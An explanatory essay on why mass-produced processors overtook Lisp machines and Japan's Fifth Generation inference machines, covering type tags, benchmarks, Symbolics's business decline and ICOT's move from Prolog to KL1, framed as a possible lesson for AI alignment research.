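# How ordinary computers overtook Lisp machines and Japan's parallel inference machines, and what that suggests about AI alignment research

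## What were Lisp and logic-programming machines, and why did people build them?

A Lisp machine was a single-user computer with a processor and operating system designed to run one programming language, Lisp. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the first ones in the 1970s, and a few American firms sold them in the 1980s. Also in the 1980s, engineers, especially those in Japan's Fifth Generation project, built inference machines, whose processors were designed for logic-programming languages such as Prolog. Both kinds of machine were used for artificial intelligence research. By the early 1990s, mass-produced processors with good compilers (programs that translate a programmer's code into the processor's instructions) ran the same software as fast or faster, for much less money. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems safe and keep them doing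 what people intend, now raises a similar question about whether methods made specially for that purpose can compete with general methods that improve every year.

### Symbolic AI and its two languages

Most AI researchers of the period worked on symbolic AI. They wrote down knowledge as symbols for objects, relations, goals and actions, and wrote programs that reasoned by manipulating those symbols. A program for diagnosing engine faults might hold several hundred rules such as "if the starter turns but the engine does not fire, check the fuel", and chain them together to reach a conclusion. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI systems, were the minority approach. They learn by adjusting their internal connections until they produce the right outputs. In *Metalogic machines*, a look back at the reasoning behind the Japanese project, Ringwood saw AI as largely about giving reasons, and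 objected that nobody could say at a conceptual level what a trained neural network had learned.

Lisp dates from the late 1950s and became the standard language for this work in the United States. Its basic data structure is the list, which is stored in memory as a chain of two-part cells. One part holds an item or its address, and the other holds the address of the next cell. A program can therefore lengthen or rearrange a list by changing a few addresses, which suits data that grow and change shape as the reasoning goes on.

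A variable in Fortran or Pascal holds one type of data, but a Lisp variable can hold any type, so the system has to check types while the program runs. Lisp's single addition operation, for example, accepts every kind of number and stops with an error message if someone tries to add a list to an integer (Matthews, Manuel and Krueger, 1986, *Matching hardware to Lisp yields peak performance*). Such checks can also prevent wrong answers. Withington (1991), in *The Lisp Machine*, compared Lisp with C, a language that stays close to the hardware. Adding 2,147,483,647 to itself in C can give −2, because the true sum does not fit in 32 bits, while Lisp switches to a larger representation and gives 4,294,967,294.

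Lisp also recovers memory automatically. Programs that work with lists create many small cells and soon stop using them. A garbage collector periodically finds and frees the unused cells. Most collectors also move the remaining data together so that the free space forms one block.

Alain Colmerauer and Robert Kowalski conceived Prolog in the early 1970s, and Colmerauer's group completed a first version in 1972. A Prolog programmer states facts and rules and then poses a query. Suppose the facts are that Ann is a parent of Bob and Cara, and that Cara is a parent of Dan. The rule is that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Given the query "who has Ann as a grandparent?", the system matches the query against the rule and sets X to Ann. This matching, called unification, fills in the variables in two expressions so that they become identical. Next the system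 looks for a child of Ann and finds Bob. Bob has no recorded children, so the system backtracks, undoing its most recent choice and trying the next possibility. With Cara in place of Bob, it finds Dan.

*1983–1993*, Van Roy's (1993) history of Prolog systems, sums up Prolog as an ordinary procedural language with unification and backtracking added. These additions let one program do several jobs. In *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*, by Körner, Leuschel and colleagues (2022), the test of a true Prolog is a two-line program that joins two lists. Given the joined list [1, 2] and two unknowns, the same program must also find every way to split the list.

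A Lisp program consists mostly of functions that compute a value from their inputs. Unlike a logic-programming language such as Prolog, Lisp has no built-in search through rules, although a programmer can write a Prolog system in Lisp. Both kinds of language rely on linked lists, types that become known only as the program runs, and automatic memory recovery. Designers of Lisp machines and logic-programming machines therefore faced much the same computing overhead, and ordinary computers eventually overtook both kinds of machine.

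### Adding two numbers in Lisp

The cost of checking types shows up in the simplest operation. A tag is a few bits, stored with each value, that say what type of value it is. On an ordinary computer a Lisp compiler has to take these bits out of the machine's normal word, typically 32 bits long, and the processor has no special knowledge of them. To add two small integers, a straightforward compiled program goes through these steps in turn:

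1. Isolate the tag of the first number, compare it with the code for small integers, and jump to a slower routine if they differ.
2. Do the same for the second number.
3. Strip the tags from both numbers.
4. Add them.
5. Check for overflow, meaning a sum too large for the bits available, and switch to a larger representation if necessary.
6. Attach a tag to the result.

Gudeman (1993), in *Representing Type Information in Dynamically Typed Languages*, calculated how many cycles, or ticks of the processor's clock, such steps take. With a four-bit tag at the low end of the word, checking the types of two numbers takes six cycles, stripping their tags takes two, adding them takes one, and tagging the result takes two. The whole operation takes eleven cycles, not counting any overflow check, and only one of them is spent on the addition itself.

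Tagged hardware checks types while it computes the sum. Moon's *Symbolics Architecture* describes how this worked in the 3600 series of Lisp machines from Symbolics, where every value carried its tag in extra bits beyond the 32 used for a number. While the arithmetic unit computed the sum and checked it for overflow, a separate tag processor examined the types of both operands, and an optional floating-point unit started on the sum in case they were floating-point numbers. If both operands were small integers and the sum fitted, the machine kept the result, and the instruction took one cycle. Otherwise the machine discarded the result and passed control to microcode.

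Lisp machines relied heavily on microcode, the low-level steps stored inside a processor that carry out its complex instructions. Microcode let a single instruction do something as elaborate as calling a function with a variable number of arguments. Designers of RISC (reduced instruction set computer) processors reasoned that compiled programs spend most of their time on simple operations, so they instead provided a few simple, fast instructions and left the compiler to build everything else from them.

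In 1986, Steenkiste and Hennessy measured how much the checks slowed real programs on such a processor. For *LISP on a Reduced-Instruction-Set-Processor*, they ran 11 Lisp programs on a simulator of MIPS-X, a RISC design from Stanford University. A bare addition took one cycle, while the system's general addition routine, with type and overflow checks, took 59. Programmers could switch to unchecked arithmetic, which made one small benchmark 6.3 times as fast, but then an overflow could produce a wrong answer with no warning. Moon defended tagged hardware as a way to avoid this choice, arguing that large, ambitious programs are never so free of bugs that removing the checks is safe, so the machine should provide both speed and safety.

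The figure of 59 cycles overstates the general problem, because most Lisp programs do little arithmetic. Steenkiste and Hennessy estimated that, across the 11 programs, about 22% of running time went to handling tags. Hardware that eliminated this work would have made the programs about 1.3 times as fast. But the researchers' Lisp system did not check types in list operations. Adding those checks lengthened the runs by 14.6% on average, which raises the possible speedup to about 1.5 times.

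Software could also recover part of this. Steenkiste and Hennessy suggested testing for small integers first and calling the general routine only when that test failed. Gudeman showed that it helps further to give small integers a tag of all zeros at the low end of the word. The processor can then add two of them without removing their tags, because the tags add up to zero. The number occupies the top of the word, so the processor's own overflow detection applies to it. The type tests drop to two cycles each, and the total falls from eleven cycles to five.

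### Reversing a list in Prolog

Prolog's usual measure of speed comes from a deliberately clumsy program, "naive reverse", which reverses a list of 30 items. With descriptive names it looks like this, where `[First|Rest]` means a list split into its first item and the remainder, and `:-` means "if":

```
reverse([], []).
reverse([First|Rest], Result) :-
    reverse(Rest, Reversed),
    join(Reversed, [First], Result).

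join([], List, List).
join([Item|Rest], List, [Item|Joined]) :-
    join(Rest, List, Joined).
```

To reverse [a, b, c, d], the program reverses [b, c, d] to get [d, c, b] and then joins [a] to the end. Joining is the slow part because `join` has to go through its entire first list one item at a time.

Each call to `reverse` or `join` counts as one logical inference. The program calls `reverse` on lists of 30 items, 29 items and so on down to the empty list, which makes 31 calls. A `join` whose first list has m items takes m + 1 calls, one for each item and one for the empty list at the end. The program performs 30 joins, with first lists of 0 to 29 items, which take 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 calls and bring the total to 31 + 465 = 496. For a list of n items, the total is (n + 1) + n(n + 1)/2 = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2.

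Logical inferences per second, or LIPS, is the number of these calls divided by the time they take. Quintus Computer Systems' *BENCH.PL* (1984), a test file from a firm that sold a Prolog compiler, repeats the reversal many times and subtracts the time taken by an equivalent empty loop. A system that completes 1,000 reversals, or 496,000 calls, in five seconds runs at 99,200 LIPS.

This measure has obvious limits. Some inferences take more work than others, since a call that has to unify large structures takes longer than a call to `join`. Naive reverse does no arithmetic and very little backtracking, and the program is so small that a designer can tune a machine to it. LIPS also doesn't reflect how efficient a program is. A sensible Prolog program reverses 30 items in about 32 calls, so it could finish far sooner than naive reverse while scoring no better in LIPS. Quintus Computer Systems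 defended the test as a rule of thumb, arguing that calling procedures and building small structures are fundamental to all Prolog programs and that results on larger benchmarks tended to agree with it. But the same file lists much that the test leaves out, including memory use, garbage collection and debugging tools. The manual of ECLiPSe, a later Prolog system, describes the test as a guide only to the speed of list processing. Comparisons between Prolog machines still have to start from LIPS figures, because those are what engineers published in the 1980s.

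### The case for special hardware around 1980

The people who built the first Lisp machines were more immediately concerned with the problems of time-sharing, the practice of dividing one large computer among many users, than with the overhead of tags. Bawden, Greenblatt and colleagues (1977) explained in *LISP Machine Progress Report* that time-sharing works when each user needs the processor only in short bursts. Lisp programs were large, highly interactive and needed a lot of computing time, so users competed for memory, and the computer spent much of its effort moving data between memory and disk. Researchers ran big jobs at night. The MIT group proposed to give each user a processor, memory and disk for the length of a session, and estimated that a complete machine would cost about $80,000 if a company manufactured it.

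The second complaint was that the PDP-10, the shared computer used for most serious Lisp work, had too little address space. Its 18-bit addresses could distinguish only 262,144 words of memory. According to the *LISP Machine Progress Report*, the algebra program MACSYMA already had trouble fitting, and future programs might need five or ten times as much room. The MIT machine had 24-bit addresses, which gave it 64 times the space. In *Computing Facilities*, a buyer's guide for new AI laboratories, Fahlman (1980) judged that the 18-bit limit had seriously held back recent AI research.

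A laboratory also could not simply buy a suitable personal computer. Single-chip microprocessors were still slow, and the machines Fahlman considered fit for serious AI work had processors built from many separate chips. The PERQ, a smaller personal machine already on sale for $30,000 to $35,000, had too little memory. Fahlman expected powerful personal machines to dominate the coming decade but told readers they would have to live with time-sharing for another year or two.

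More broadly, people also believed that conventional computers suited AI badly. Creeger (1983), in *Lisp Machines Come Out Of The Lab*, noted that Lisp had until then run on mainframes optimised for numerical work. Ringwood gave the theoretical argument that a standard "von Neumann" computer passes all data between processor and memory through a single channel. AI programs do little arithmetic and make many scattered references to memory, so that channel becomes the bottleneck, and the proposed remedy was a parallel machine with many processors. The Japanese planners accordingly started from a language, Prolog, and designed hardware to run it. Ringwood did not claim that the arguments for this approach were compelling. He also passed on a warning from David Ungar and David Patterson that clever hardware features for Smalltalk, another language that checks types at run time, had each sped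 up their own operation but made little difference to overall performance.

Much of this was a case for better computers in general. Moon acknowledged that the arguments against time-sharing were also arguments for any single-user machine, even a PC. The address problem was limited to one ageing family of computers. The Vax, a newer conventional design from the same manufacturer, had 32-bit addresses, and Fahlman thought it would become the superior machine for AI once its software caught up. Even the MIT group called its own processor "very unspecialized". Most of the support for Lisp was in the microcode, and the group reported that plain hardware had proved faster, cheaper and easier to debug. The remaining argument for Lisp hardware in particular was the time spent checking types and calling functions.

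Moore's law also weakened that argument. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. Fahlman's case for personal machines rested on the same trend. Computers grew cheaper each year while staff grew more expensive, so it made sense to waste some machine time to save researchers' time. But ordinary processors also benefited from the trend. If speed doubled every two years along with the number of components, a conventional processor would need only about fourteen months to gain the factor of 1.5 that perfect tag hardware could have given Steenkiste and Hennessy's programs.

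## How did Lisp machines work, and why did ordinary workstations replace them?

### From one laboratory to several firms

Lisp hardware kept its lead over ordinary processors long enough to support a small industry. In a working paper of November 1974, Richard Greenblatt of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory described a project to demonstrate a Lisp machine. The laboratory's first model, the CONS, needed a mainframe's support. Its successor, the CADR, was a networked personal computer, and the laboratory had built more than 30 by 1979. The designers had fitted the CADR's instructions to Lisp, so its programs took up little memory. *Symbolics, Inc*, an MIT student case study of the leading manufacturer by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reports that a short factorial function compiled to 160 bits of instructions on the CADR and 576 bits on the PDP-10.

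The project's members then disagreed about how to sell the machine. Greenblatt wanted to be chief executive of a company with no outside investment. In *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, Weinreb recalled that the others doubted Greenblatt could run a company, and argued that a hardware manufacturer needs capital. Greenblatt founded Lisp Machines, Inc. (LMI) in 1979. Most of the others, including Weinreb, founded Symbolics in 1980, so Weinreb's recollection is one side's account.

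Symbolics began in 1981 with a re-engineered CADR, the LM-2, and soon replaced it with the 3600 series. LMI also sold the CADR at first. By late 1983 it had the Lambda, which Creeger described as a CADR descendant built around NuBus, a fast standard connection between circuit boards. Texas Instruments based its Explorer on an LMI design, and Xerox sold machines for its own dialect, Interlisp. According to Withington, who worked at Symbolics, another firm entered the market as late as 1986.

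The first commercial machines cost about $150,000 and were as large as a minicomputer. The last ones were $10,000 boards that plugged into an Apple Macintosh. Few were ever sold. Harvey Newquist, who edited a newsletter on the AI industry, put the worldwide total at about 7,000 in 1988. Symbolics's product revenue peaked at $101.6 million in fiscal 1986, then fell to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. Its service revenue doubled over the same period, from $12.6 million to $25.5 million, but this offset less than a third of the decline. LMI went bankrupt in 1987. By July 1991 only Symbolics was still trying to sell Lisp workstations, at about a sixth of its peak size, and it filed for bankruptcy soon afterwards.

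### Inside the Symbolics 3600

Every word of memory in the 3600 had 36 bits. A small integer or a floating-point number used 32 bits for its value and two for its tag. Most other values consisted of a 28-bit address and a six-bit tag, which left room for many more types. The remaining two bits helped to store lists compactly. If the next item of a list was in the next word of memory, the 3600 recorded this in those two bits and left out that word's address. A list of two items then took two words instead of four.

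Some tags marked words that held no ordinary data. A variable with no value yet contained a special marker, and trying to read it stopped the program with an error message naming the variable. Another kind of word, the forwarding pointer, redirected the processor to a new location. Moon, one of the machine's designers, estimated that the four extra bits per word added 10% to main memory and 11% to disk space for numerical data.

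The processor kept the values it was working on in a stack, where values are added and removed at the top. Most processors use general-purpose registers for this, which are small, fast stores, but this one had none. A fast buffer held about the top 1,024 words of the stack, and in each cycle the processor could read two values from the buffer and write one. Many instructions were Lisp functions, such as the one that fetches the first item of a list.

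When a program called a function, microcode matched the supplied arguments to those the function expected, filled in any defaults, and saved enough information for a programmer to inspect the call later. This took fewer than 20 cycles for a function with one argument. Moon thought fast calls mattered for the quality of programs as well as their speed, because programmers will write contorted code to avoid slow calls.

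Hardware also helped with reclaiming memory. A garbage collector that moves data has to find every address that refers to it, and on a conventional computer the same bits might be an address or a number. On the 3600, the tag showed which they were. Symbolics's collector worked in small steps to avoid long pauses, and concentrated on recently created data, most of which a Lisp program soon discards. This requires the system to detect when a program stores a reference to new data inside old data, and to keep the program from using an outdated address. These checks on each read or write are called barriers, and Withington credited Lisp machines with pioneering them. Russell Noftsker, Symbolics's chief executive, told Graylin and colleagues that programs ran faster with the collector on than off. That is possible if the collector packs the data in use closer together, reducing disk traffic, but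 the case study has no measurements of it.

Symbolics wrote its entire operating system in Lisp. Owners could read, change and recompile the source code until the company concluded that Texas Instruments was reverse-engineering the system and stopped distributing the code. When a program failed, the programmer could examine the function calls that led to the error, correct a function and resume the program. Noftsker claimed that this made developers ten times as productive as on a Vax. Nobody seems to have tested the claim, but former users remember the system with unusual affection. When Amoroso (2025) shared Tim Bradshaw's critical essay *The lost cause of the Lisp machines* with a Lisp mailing list, Tim Daly replied that its criticisms were "rationally valid" but missed the point. Daly had kept a Symbolics machine in the office for about five years and called it "a mind-expression machine".

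Little of what Daly praised depends on tagged words. Moon argued for the hardware on the grounds that a conventional processor could offer the same facilities only by giving up speed or safety. Benchmarks can partly show how much it would have to give up.

### The Gabriel benchmarks

The standard tests were a set of short programs that Richard Gabriel published in 1985. The best known, TAK, does almost nothing but call itself:

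```
tak(x, y, z) = z     if y ≥ x
tak(x, y, z) = tak(tak(x−1, y, z), tak(y−1, z, x), tak(z−1, x, y))     otherwise
```

TAK makes 63,609 function calls when started with the values 18, 12 and 6, so its running time depends almost entirely on the speed of function calls and small-integer arithmetic. BOYER, which is closer to the AI programs of the time, uses rewriting rules to simplify logical expressions and then checks whether the result is always true. TRIANG searches for solutions to a puzzle in which pegs jump over one another on a triangular board.

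*Gabriel Benchmarks*, an internal table made around the end of 1987 by GigaMos Systems, the company that succeeded LMI, collects results for several Lisp machines and two Sun workstations. The Sun 3/260 used the Motorola 68020, a mass-produced microprocessor, and the newer Sun 4/260 used a RISC processor. The times below are in seconds, and a dash means the table has no result. The fetch unit, an addition to the 3600, loaded instructions before the processor needed them. The last column shows the K, an experimental Lisp processor discussed later.

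| Program | 3600 | 3600 with fetch unit | Explorer II | Sun 3/260 | Sun 4/260 | K, December 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAK | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.254 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.032 |
| BOYER | 11.99 | 9.40 | 6.03 | 6.58 | 3.40 | 1.764 |
| BROWSE (searches an AI-style database) | 30.80 | 21.43 | 12.60 | 22.1 | 5.09 | – |
| TRAVERSE (walks through linked structures) | 49.95 | 35.34 | 35.02 | 25.24 | 6.51 | 10.274 |
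| DERIV (differentiates formulas) | 5.12 | 3.79 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 0.727 |
| PUZZLE (packs blocks into a box) | 13.89 | 11.04 | 5.773 | 4.30 | 1.70 | 7.857 |
| TRIANG | 151.70 | 116.99 | 80.994 | 71.83 | 28.14 | 42.6 |
| FFT (Fourier transform) | 4.75 | 3.87 | – | 69.46 | – | – |

The full table has results for both the 3600 and the Sun 4/260 on 11 programs. The Sun was faster on all of them, by between 3.5 times on BOYER and 15 times on a variant of TAK, with a median of 5.8. Adding the fetch unit to the 3600 reduces the median to 4.2. But the 3600 was several years older than the Sun, so Texas Instruments' newer model, the Explorer II, is a fairer comparison. The Sun was also faster than the Explorer II on all 12 programs they shared, by between 1.4 and 5.4 times.

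Even without a RISC processor, the Sun 3/260 roughly matched the Explorer II on several programs in the table above and beat the basic 3600 on 19 of 20 programs. The 3600 was faster only on FFT, which does a lot of floating-point arithmetic and took the Sun nearly 15 times as long. The table has no FFT result for the newer Sun 4/260, so it does not show whether that workstation had the same weakness.

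GigaMos Systems competed with every company in the table. The document was confidential, which makes it less likely to be marketing, but nobody outside the company checked it. A bigger problem is that the Sun programs had full type declarations, which tell the compiler in advance what type each variable will hold so that it can leave out type checks. The 3600 always did these checks. GigaMos expected that, without the declarations, the Suns' times would rise to multiples of the Explorer II's.

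Moon had already objected to the benchmarks themselves in January 1987. They were written in the Lisp of about 1970, without the newer features that large programs relied on, and were too small to be much affected by garbage collection or by traffic between memory and disk. Moon also compared three machines on BOYER, adjusting for clock speed. The 3640, a model in the 3600 series, came out 2.1 times as fast as a 68020 running without checks, but the adjustment scaled the 68020 down from 16 to 10 MHz. Compared with the 68020 at its actual speed, the 3640 was only about 1.3 times as fast, and faster versions of the 68020 followed.

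The same comparison included two Lisp systems on the Vax. The 3640 was 1.75 times as fast as one and 3.9 times as fast as the other. The better Lisp system was therefore 2.2 times as fast as the other on the same conventional computer, a difference about as large as Moon's adjusted figure for the advantage of Lisp hardware over the 68020.

### How much did the declarations matter?

Steenkiste and Hennessy's simulations of the RISC processor MIPS-X allow an estimate of how much the Sun 4/260 gained by omitting checks. In the simulations, unchecked arithmetic gave a 6.3-fold speedup on the TAK benchmark. Slowing the Sun by the same factor would raise its TAK time from 0.08 to about 0.50 seconds. That is twice the Explorer II's time, as GigaMos predicted, and between the two results for the 3600. The declarations that removed the checks could therefore account for nearly all of the Sun's lead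 on TAK.

Integer declarations and missing type checks could not account for the Sun's lead on BOYER. The program spent no measurable time on general arithmetic in the MIPS-X runs, so declaring numbers to be integers would hardly have helped. It does need checks on lists, and adding those slowed the test programs by 14.6% on average. A slowdown of that size would raise the Sun's time from 3.40 to about 3.9 seconds, still less than half the time of the 3600 with its fetch unit. This estimate is rough because it applies results from one processor and Lisp system to another. But the Sun would have to become 2.8 times slower to lose its lead on BOYER, and nothing in the MIPS-X measurements suggests that list checks would slow it nearly that much.

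Comparing individual operations leads to a similar conclusion. The 3640 had a cycle time of about 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while MIPS-X's designers projected a cycle time of 50 nanoseconds.

| Operation | Symbolics 3640 | MIPS-X |
|---|---|---|
| Add two small integers, general routine | 1 cycle, 200 ns | 59 cycles, 2,950 ns |
| Add two small integers, Gudeman's best tags | not needed | 5 cycles, 250 ns |
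| Fetch the first item of a list, no type check | not available | 2 or 3 cycles, 100 to 150 ns |
| Fetch the first item of a list, with type check | 4 cycles, 800 ns | 5 or 6 cycles, 250 to 300 ns |

The five cycles are Gudeman's count for a well-chosen tag without an overflow check, and the last row assumes three more for a type check, also from Gudeman. Tagged hardware was far faster than the general addition routine but barely faster than a carefully designed one. MIPS-X was much faster at list access, which these programs do far more often than arithmetic, because of its faster clock. The comparison favors MIPS-X, though, because the simulator counted only processor cycles, while the 3640 took four cycles for a list access mainly because of slow memory.

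Tags were also only one of several sources of overhead. The 11 programs spent almost 25% of their time calling functions and returning from them, slightly more than the 22% they spent on tags. Creating new list cells took another 11%, which Steenkiste and Hennessy thought a better compiler could reduce to about 3% by inserting the instructions directly instead of calling a routine. Tag hardware could not save the full 22% either, because some tag checks did the job of tests that a program would need even without tags. For example, a function that joins two lists has to test whether it has reached the end of the first one, and their Lisp system did this by inspecting a tag.

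Checking types and index ranges slowed some programs more than others. One benchmark, a version of TRAVERSE, spent 38% of its time on operations on vectors, which are numbered rows of values, with the checks on and 3% with them off. Programs like this one did face the choice Moon described between speed and safety.

### The K processor

LMI's engineers responded to the Sun workstations with a new design, the K. *Overview of the K Architecture* (Rauen, 1988) describes a processor heavily optimised for Lisp on one circuit board, with its memory on a second. The processor had special hardware for function calls. It also had 256 sets of registers, so that a function could have its own set without first saving the caller's values to memory. The memory board helped with garbage collection. After LMI's bankruptcy, GigaMos continued the work, and by April 1988 it was using the boards internally and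 designing a version on chips.

The K ran TAK in 0.032 seconds, two and a half times as fast as the Sun 4/260. That also beat the fastest time GigaMos listed for any other computer, 0.044 seconds on a Cray X-MP supercomputer. The K narrowly beat the Cray on BOYER too.

GigaMos listed two sets of results for the K. Only the later set, dated December 23, 1987, seems to come from a working machine, since it doesn't mention simulation and lists programs that could not run yet. In the earlier set, the times for TAK, BOYER, DERIV and three other tests came from simulation, and engineers calculated the times for TRIANG and STAK, a variant of TAK, from measurements of how the programs behaved. The simulated time for TAK, 0.031 seconds, was almost exactly right, but other estimates were too low. DERIV took 0.727 seconds instead of 0.39, TRIANG took 42.6 instead of 15.8, and STAK took 0.726 instead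 of 0.1.

In the December figures, the K was faster than the Sun 4/260 on five of the ten programs both ran, and slower on the other five. GigaMos expected compiler improvements to speed up TRIANG and PUZZLE, two of the programs on which the K did worst. So at the end of 1987 a new Lisp processor could still compete with a new RISC workstation, at least in the laboratory. But the K never reached the market, while the Sun was already on sale and ran a lot of other software.

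### Why customers stopped buying Lisp machines

Graylin and colleagues report that by 1988 a 3600-series machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a Sun that ran Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000. The $14,000 Sun was not the 4/260 used in the benchmarks, so its price should not be combined with those speeds, but it was enough for many buyers. Weinreb admitted that Lisp on conventional hardware had become good enough for most purposes, though still not quite as good as Symbolics's own. In a comment reproduced by lemonodor (2007), the programmer Paul Graham went further, recalling that Lucid's Lisp on a Sun was as fast as Symbolics's. He added that speed alone would not have been a reason to switch, and that the deciding factor was the needless complexity of Lisp machines.

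In 1991 Withington disputed that Lisp machines had lost on speed. He wrote that they still matched or beat the latest RISC computers on Lisp benchmarks and, more often, on demanding applications, and that companies selling Lisp for RISC machines admitted this, but he gave no figures. The GigaMos table shows that the 3600 and the Explorer II had fallen behind by the end of 1987, but it does not refute his claim, because Symbolics had newer processors by 1991.

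The usual explanation for the price of Lisp machines is that too few were sold to pay for new chips, but processor costs seem to explain only part of the difference in price from the Sun. Moon accepted in 1987 that conventional hardware would always be a couple of years ahead in speed and price, because far more people bought it. He hoped that better software would make up for this, and pointed out that the processor usually contributed less than 25% of a system's cost. That figure is a fair defence of tagged processors, but it also implies that if Symbolics had got its processors for nothing and passed on the whole saving, its cheapest machine would still have cost about $27,000, nearly twice as much as the Sun.

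Most of the difference must therefore have come from elsewhere, and the case study points to development costs. Symbolics designed its own monitors, circuit boards, operating system, network software and email, and in 1987 it spent twice the industry average on research and development. It had to recover these costs, as well as those of its processor, from a few thousand customers. Moon later told Graylin and colleagues that the company had wasted a lot of time on early versions of technologies, such as laser printers and high-resolution displays, that others soon made better and more cheaply. Sun could buy its processors from Motorola and spread its other costs over a much larger market.

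It was also hard to sell finished programs for Lisp machines. Weinreb divided Symbolics's customers into those who developed software on the machines and those who wanted to run someone else's application. The company did well with the first group but knew it needed the second to grow. Only one firm ever built a major product that ran solely on Symbolics machines. The firm was ICAD, and the product was a computer-aided design system.

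Most of the other potential customers wanted hardware that could also run other software, and by then a lot of software ran on Unix, an operating system available on workstations from many manufacturers. Lisp machines were poorly suited to such work. A Vax ran a standard Fortran benchmark 1.8 times as fast as the 3640, and Noftsker conceded that a well-written database would also run faster on a Vax.

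Symbolics tried to let customers develop programs on its machines and then run them on cheaper ones. It produced a Lisp for the PC and worked with Intel on software for the 386 processor, but its board cancelled the Intel project in the mid-1980s to save money. The company also refused for years to sell its software without its hardware, although many customers wanted only the software. Graylin and colleagues conclude that Symbolics ignored the wider market. Weinreb replied that the company constantly discussed selling through other firms but managed it only once. Either way, people who only wanted to run a finished Lisp program had little reason to buy a Lisp machine.

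Falling demand for expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of hand-written rules to a specialist's task, also hurt Lisp machine makers. Academics and the industry had promised far too much for these systems, and Weinreb dates the backlash to about 1988. The US military research agency DARPA, which had funded many of Symbolics's customers, cut its spending in the late 1980s. Graylin and colleagues particularly stressed funding from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, but Weinreb doubted that it had paid for many of the machines.

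Some expert systems did work well. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) reports that American Express's system for detecting credit-card fraud, which ran on Symbolics machines, earned an estimated annual return of 45% to 67%. Companies kept using expert systems after the backlash, but they often wrote them in languages other than Lisp, which was nearly as bad for Symbolics as if companies had stopped using them.

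The company's own management did further damage. It expected growth that never came and signed long leases on large offices and a new factory. A glut of office space then prevented the company from subletting them. Noftsker and the company's president, Brian Sear, fought over whether to sell the software separately and compete more broadly with Sun, and in early 1988 the board forced both out. According to Weinreb, employees felt that any colleague who disputed that Lisp machines were superior "just didn't get it".

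These mistakes may explain why Symbolics failed when it did, but they cannot explain why LMI, Texas Instruments and Xerox also left the business. All four faced competition from cheap workstations and a decline in expert systems. The timing suggests that workstations mattered more. Symbolics's product revenue had already fallen by 19% in fiscal 1987, before the worst of the backlash. Sun's RISC machines could not yet have taken many orders, but workstations with ordinary Motorola chips were already good enough. Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, also thought that Symbolics would have run into trouble even without a collapse in AI, because it had neglected customers who wanted to run finished programs. The growth in service revenue also fits this explanation, since existing owners kept paying for support while new buyers went elsewhere.

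Symbolics eventually stopped trying to replace ordinary computers and put its processor on a board that plugged into a Macintosh. Later it stopped making processors and moved its software to the Alpha, a fast commercial chip from Digital Equipment Corporation. According to Weinreb, both moves came too late to save the company. The latest version of Symbolics' operating system, Genera, was released in July 2026 and runs on standard PC processors and Apple's current Macs.

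## What did Japan's Fifth Generation project build?

### The plan and the publicity

While Symbolics and its rivals competed for customers, the Japanese government was paying for a larger attempt to build computers around a programming language. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, passes on an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's senior researchers. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set up a committee in 1979, which met more than a hundred times before settling the plan at the end of 1981. Earlier national projects had helped Japanese firms catch up with foreign technology, but this one was meant to produce original technology, and the planners accepted that it might fail.

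The committee wanted computers that drew conclusions from large stores of knowledge and used many processors at once. Engineers would design the machines to run a logic-programming language, and programmers would write all the software in it. The plan set a target of a prototype with 1,000 processors running at 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). The project's first machine was due to reach only 30,000 LIPS.

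In 1982 MITI and private companies founded ICOT, the Tokyo institute that ran the project. Work lasted a year longer than planned, from fiscal 1982 through fiscal 1992, which ended in March 1993. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993) gives the staff as around 100 young engineers and the total cost as 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. That is about four times Symbolics's product revenue in its best year. MITI spent about 8 billion yen on basic technology in the first three years, 22 billion on subsystems in the next four, and most of the rest on the final prototype.

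The public expected much more than fast logic programs. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, wrote that the announcement shocked Western researchers, partly because it put artificial intelligence at the centre of a national programme. The grander aims reported in the press came partly from the project itself. Moto-oka, the Tokyo University professor who chaired ICOT's main committee, had written in 1982 that in these systems "intelligence will be greatly improved to match that of a human being". Gaines saw a commercial reason for such promises, which was that chip makers would soon produce more than professional users could absorb and so needed computers that anyone could use, preferably by talking to them.

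Seven years into the project, ICOT showed a machine with 16 processors at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* reported that it was about the size of two refrigerators and did not talk. ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that the main goal was now parallel processing and programming for it, not language comprehension. One analyst complained that the Japanese had promised 1,000 processors and had managed only 64 in their largest machine. That complaint was unfair, since the plan had always left the big prototype to the final stage, but the complaint about the machine's intelligence was harder to answer.

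### From Prolog to KL1

ICOT began with Prolog, which works through its goals one at a time. Furukawa called this lack of concurrency a serious problem, because programmers could not use the language to describe activities that run at the same time and exchange data. Researchers elsewhere had started to design logic languages that could do this. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT studied them and produced a simpler one, Guarded Horn Clauses. It became the core of KL1, the language of the project's later software.

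In KL1, the list-joining program shown earlier in Prolog looks like this:

```
join([], List, Result) :- true |
    Result = List.
join([Item|Rest], List, Result) :- true |
    Result = [Item|Joined],
    join(Rest, List, Joined).
```

The condition between `:-` and the vertical bar is the guard. The system can choose a clause only if the call's inputs match the clause's first line and the guard succeeds. Here the guard is `true`, but another program might use a test such as `Item > 0`. While checking a clause, the system cannot fill in any of the caller's variables. Once a clause passes, the system commits to it, gives up the alternatives and runs the part after the bar, which produces the output.

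Suppose another part of the program is still producing the first list. The choice of clause depends on whether that list is empty, so `join` waits. When the first item arrives, `join` copies it to the result and waits for the next. A third part of the program can start using the result before `join` has finished, and all three parts can run on different processors. Each variable receives a value only once, so no process can read a value that another process later changes.

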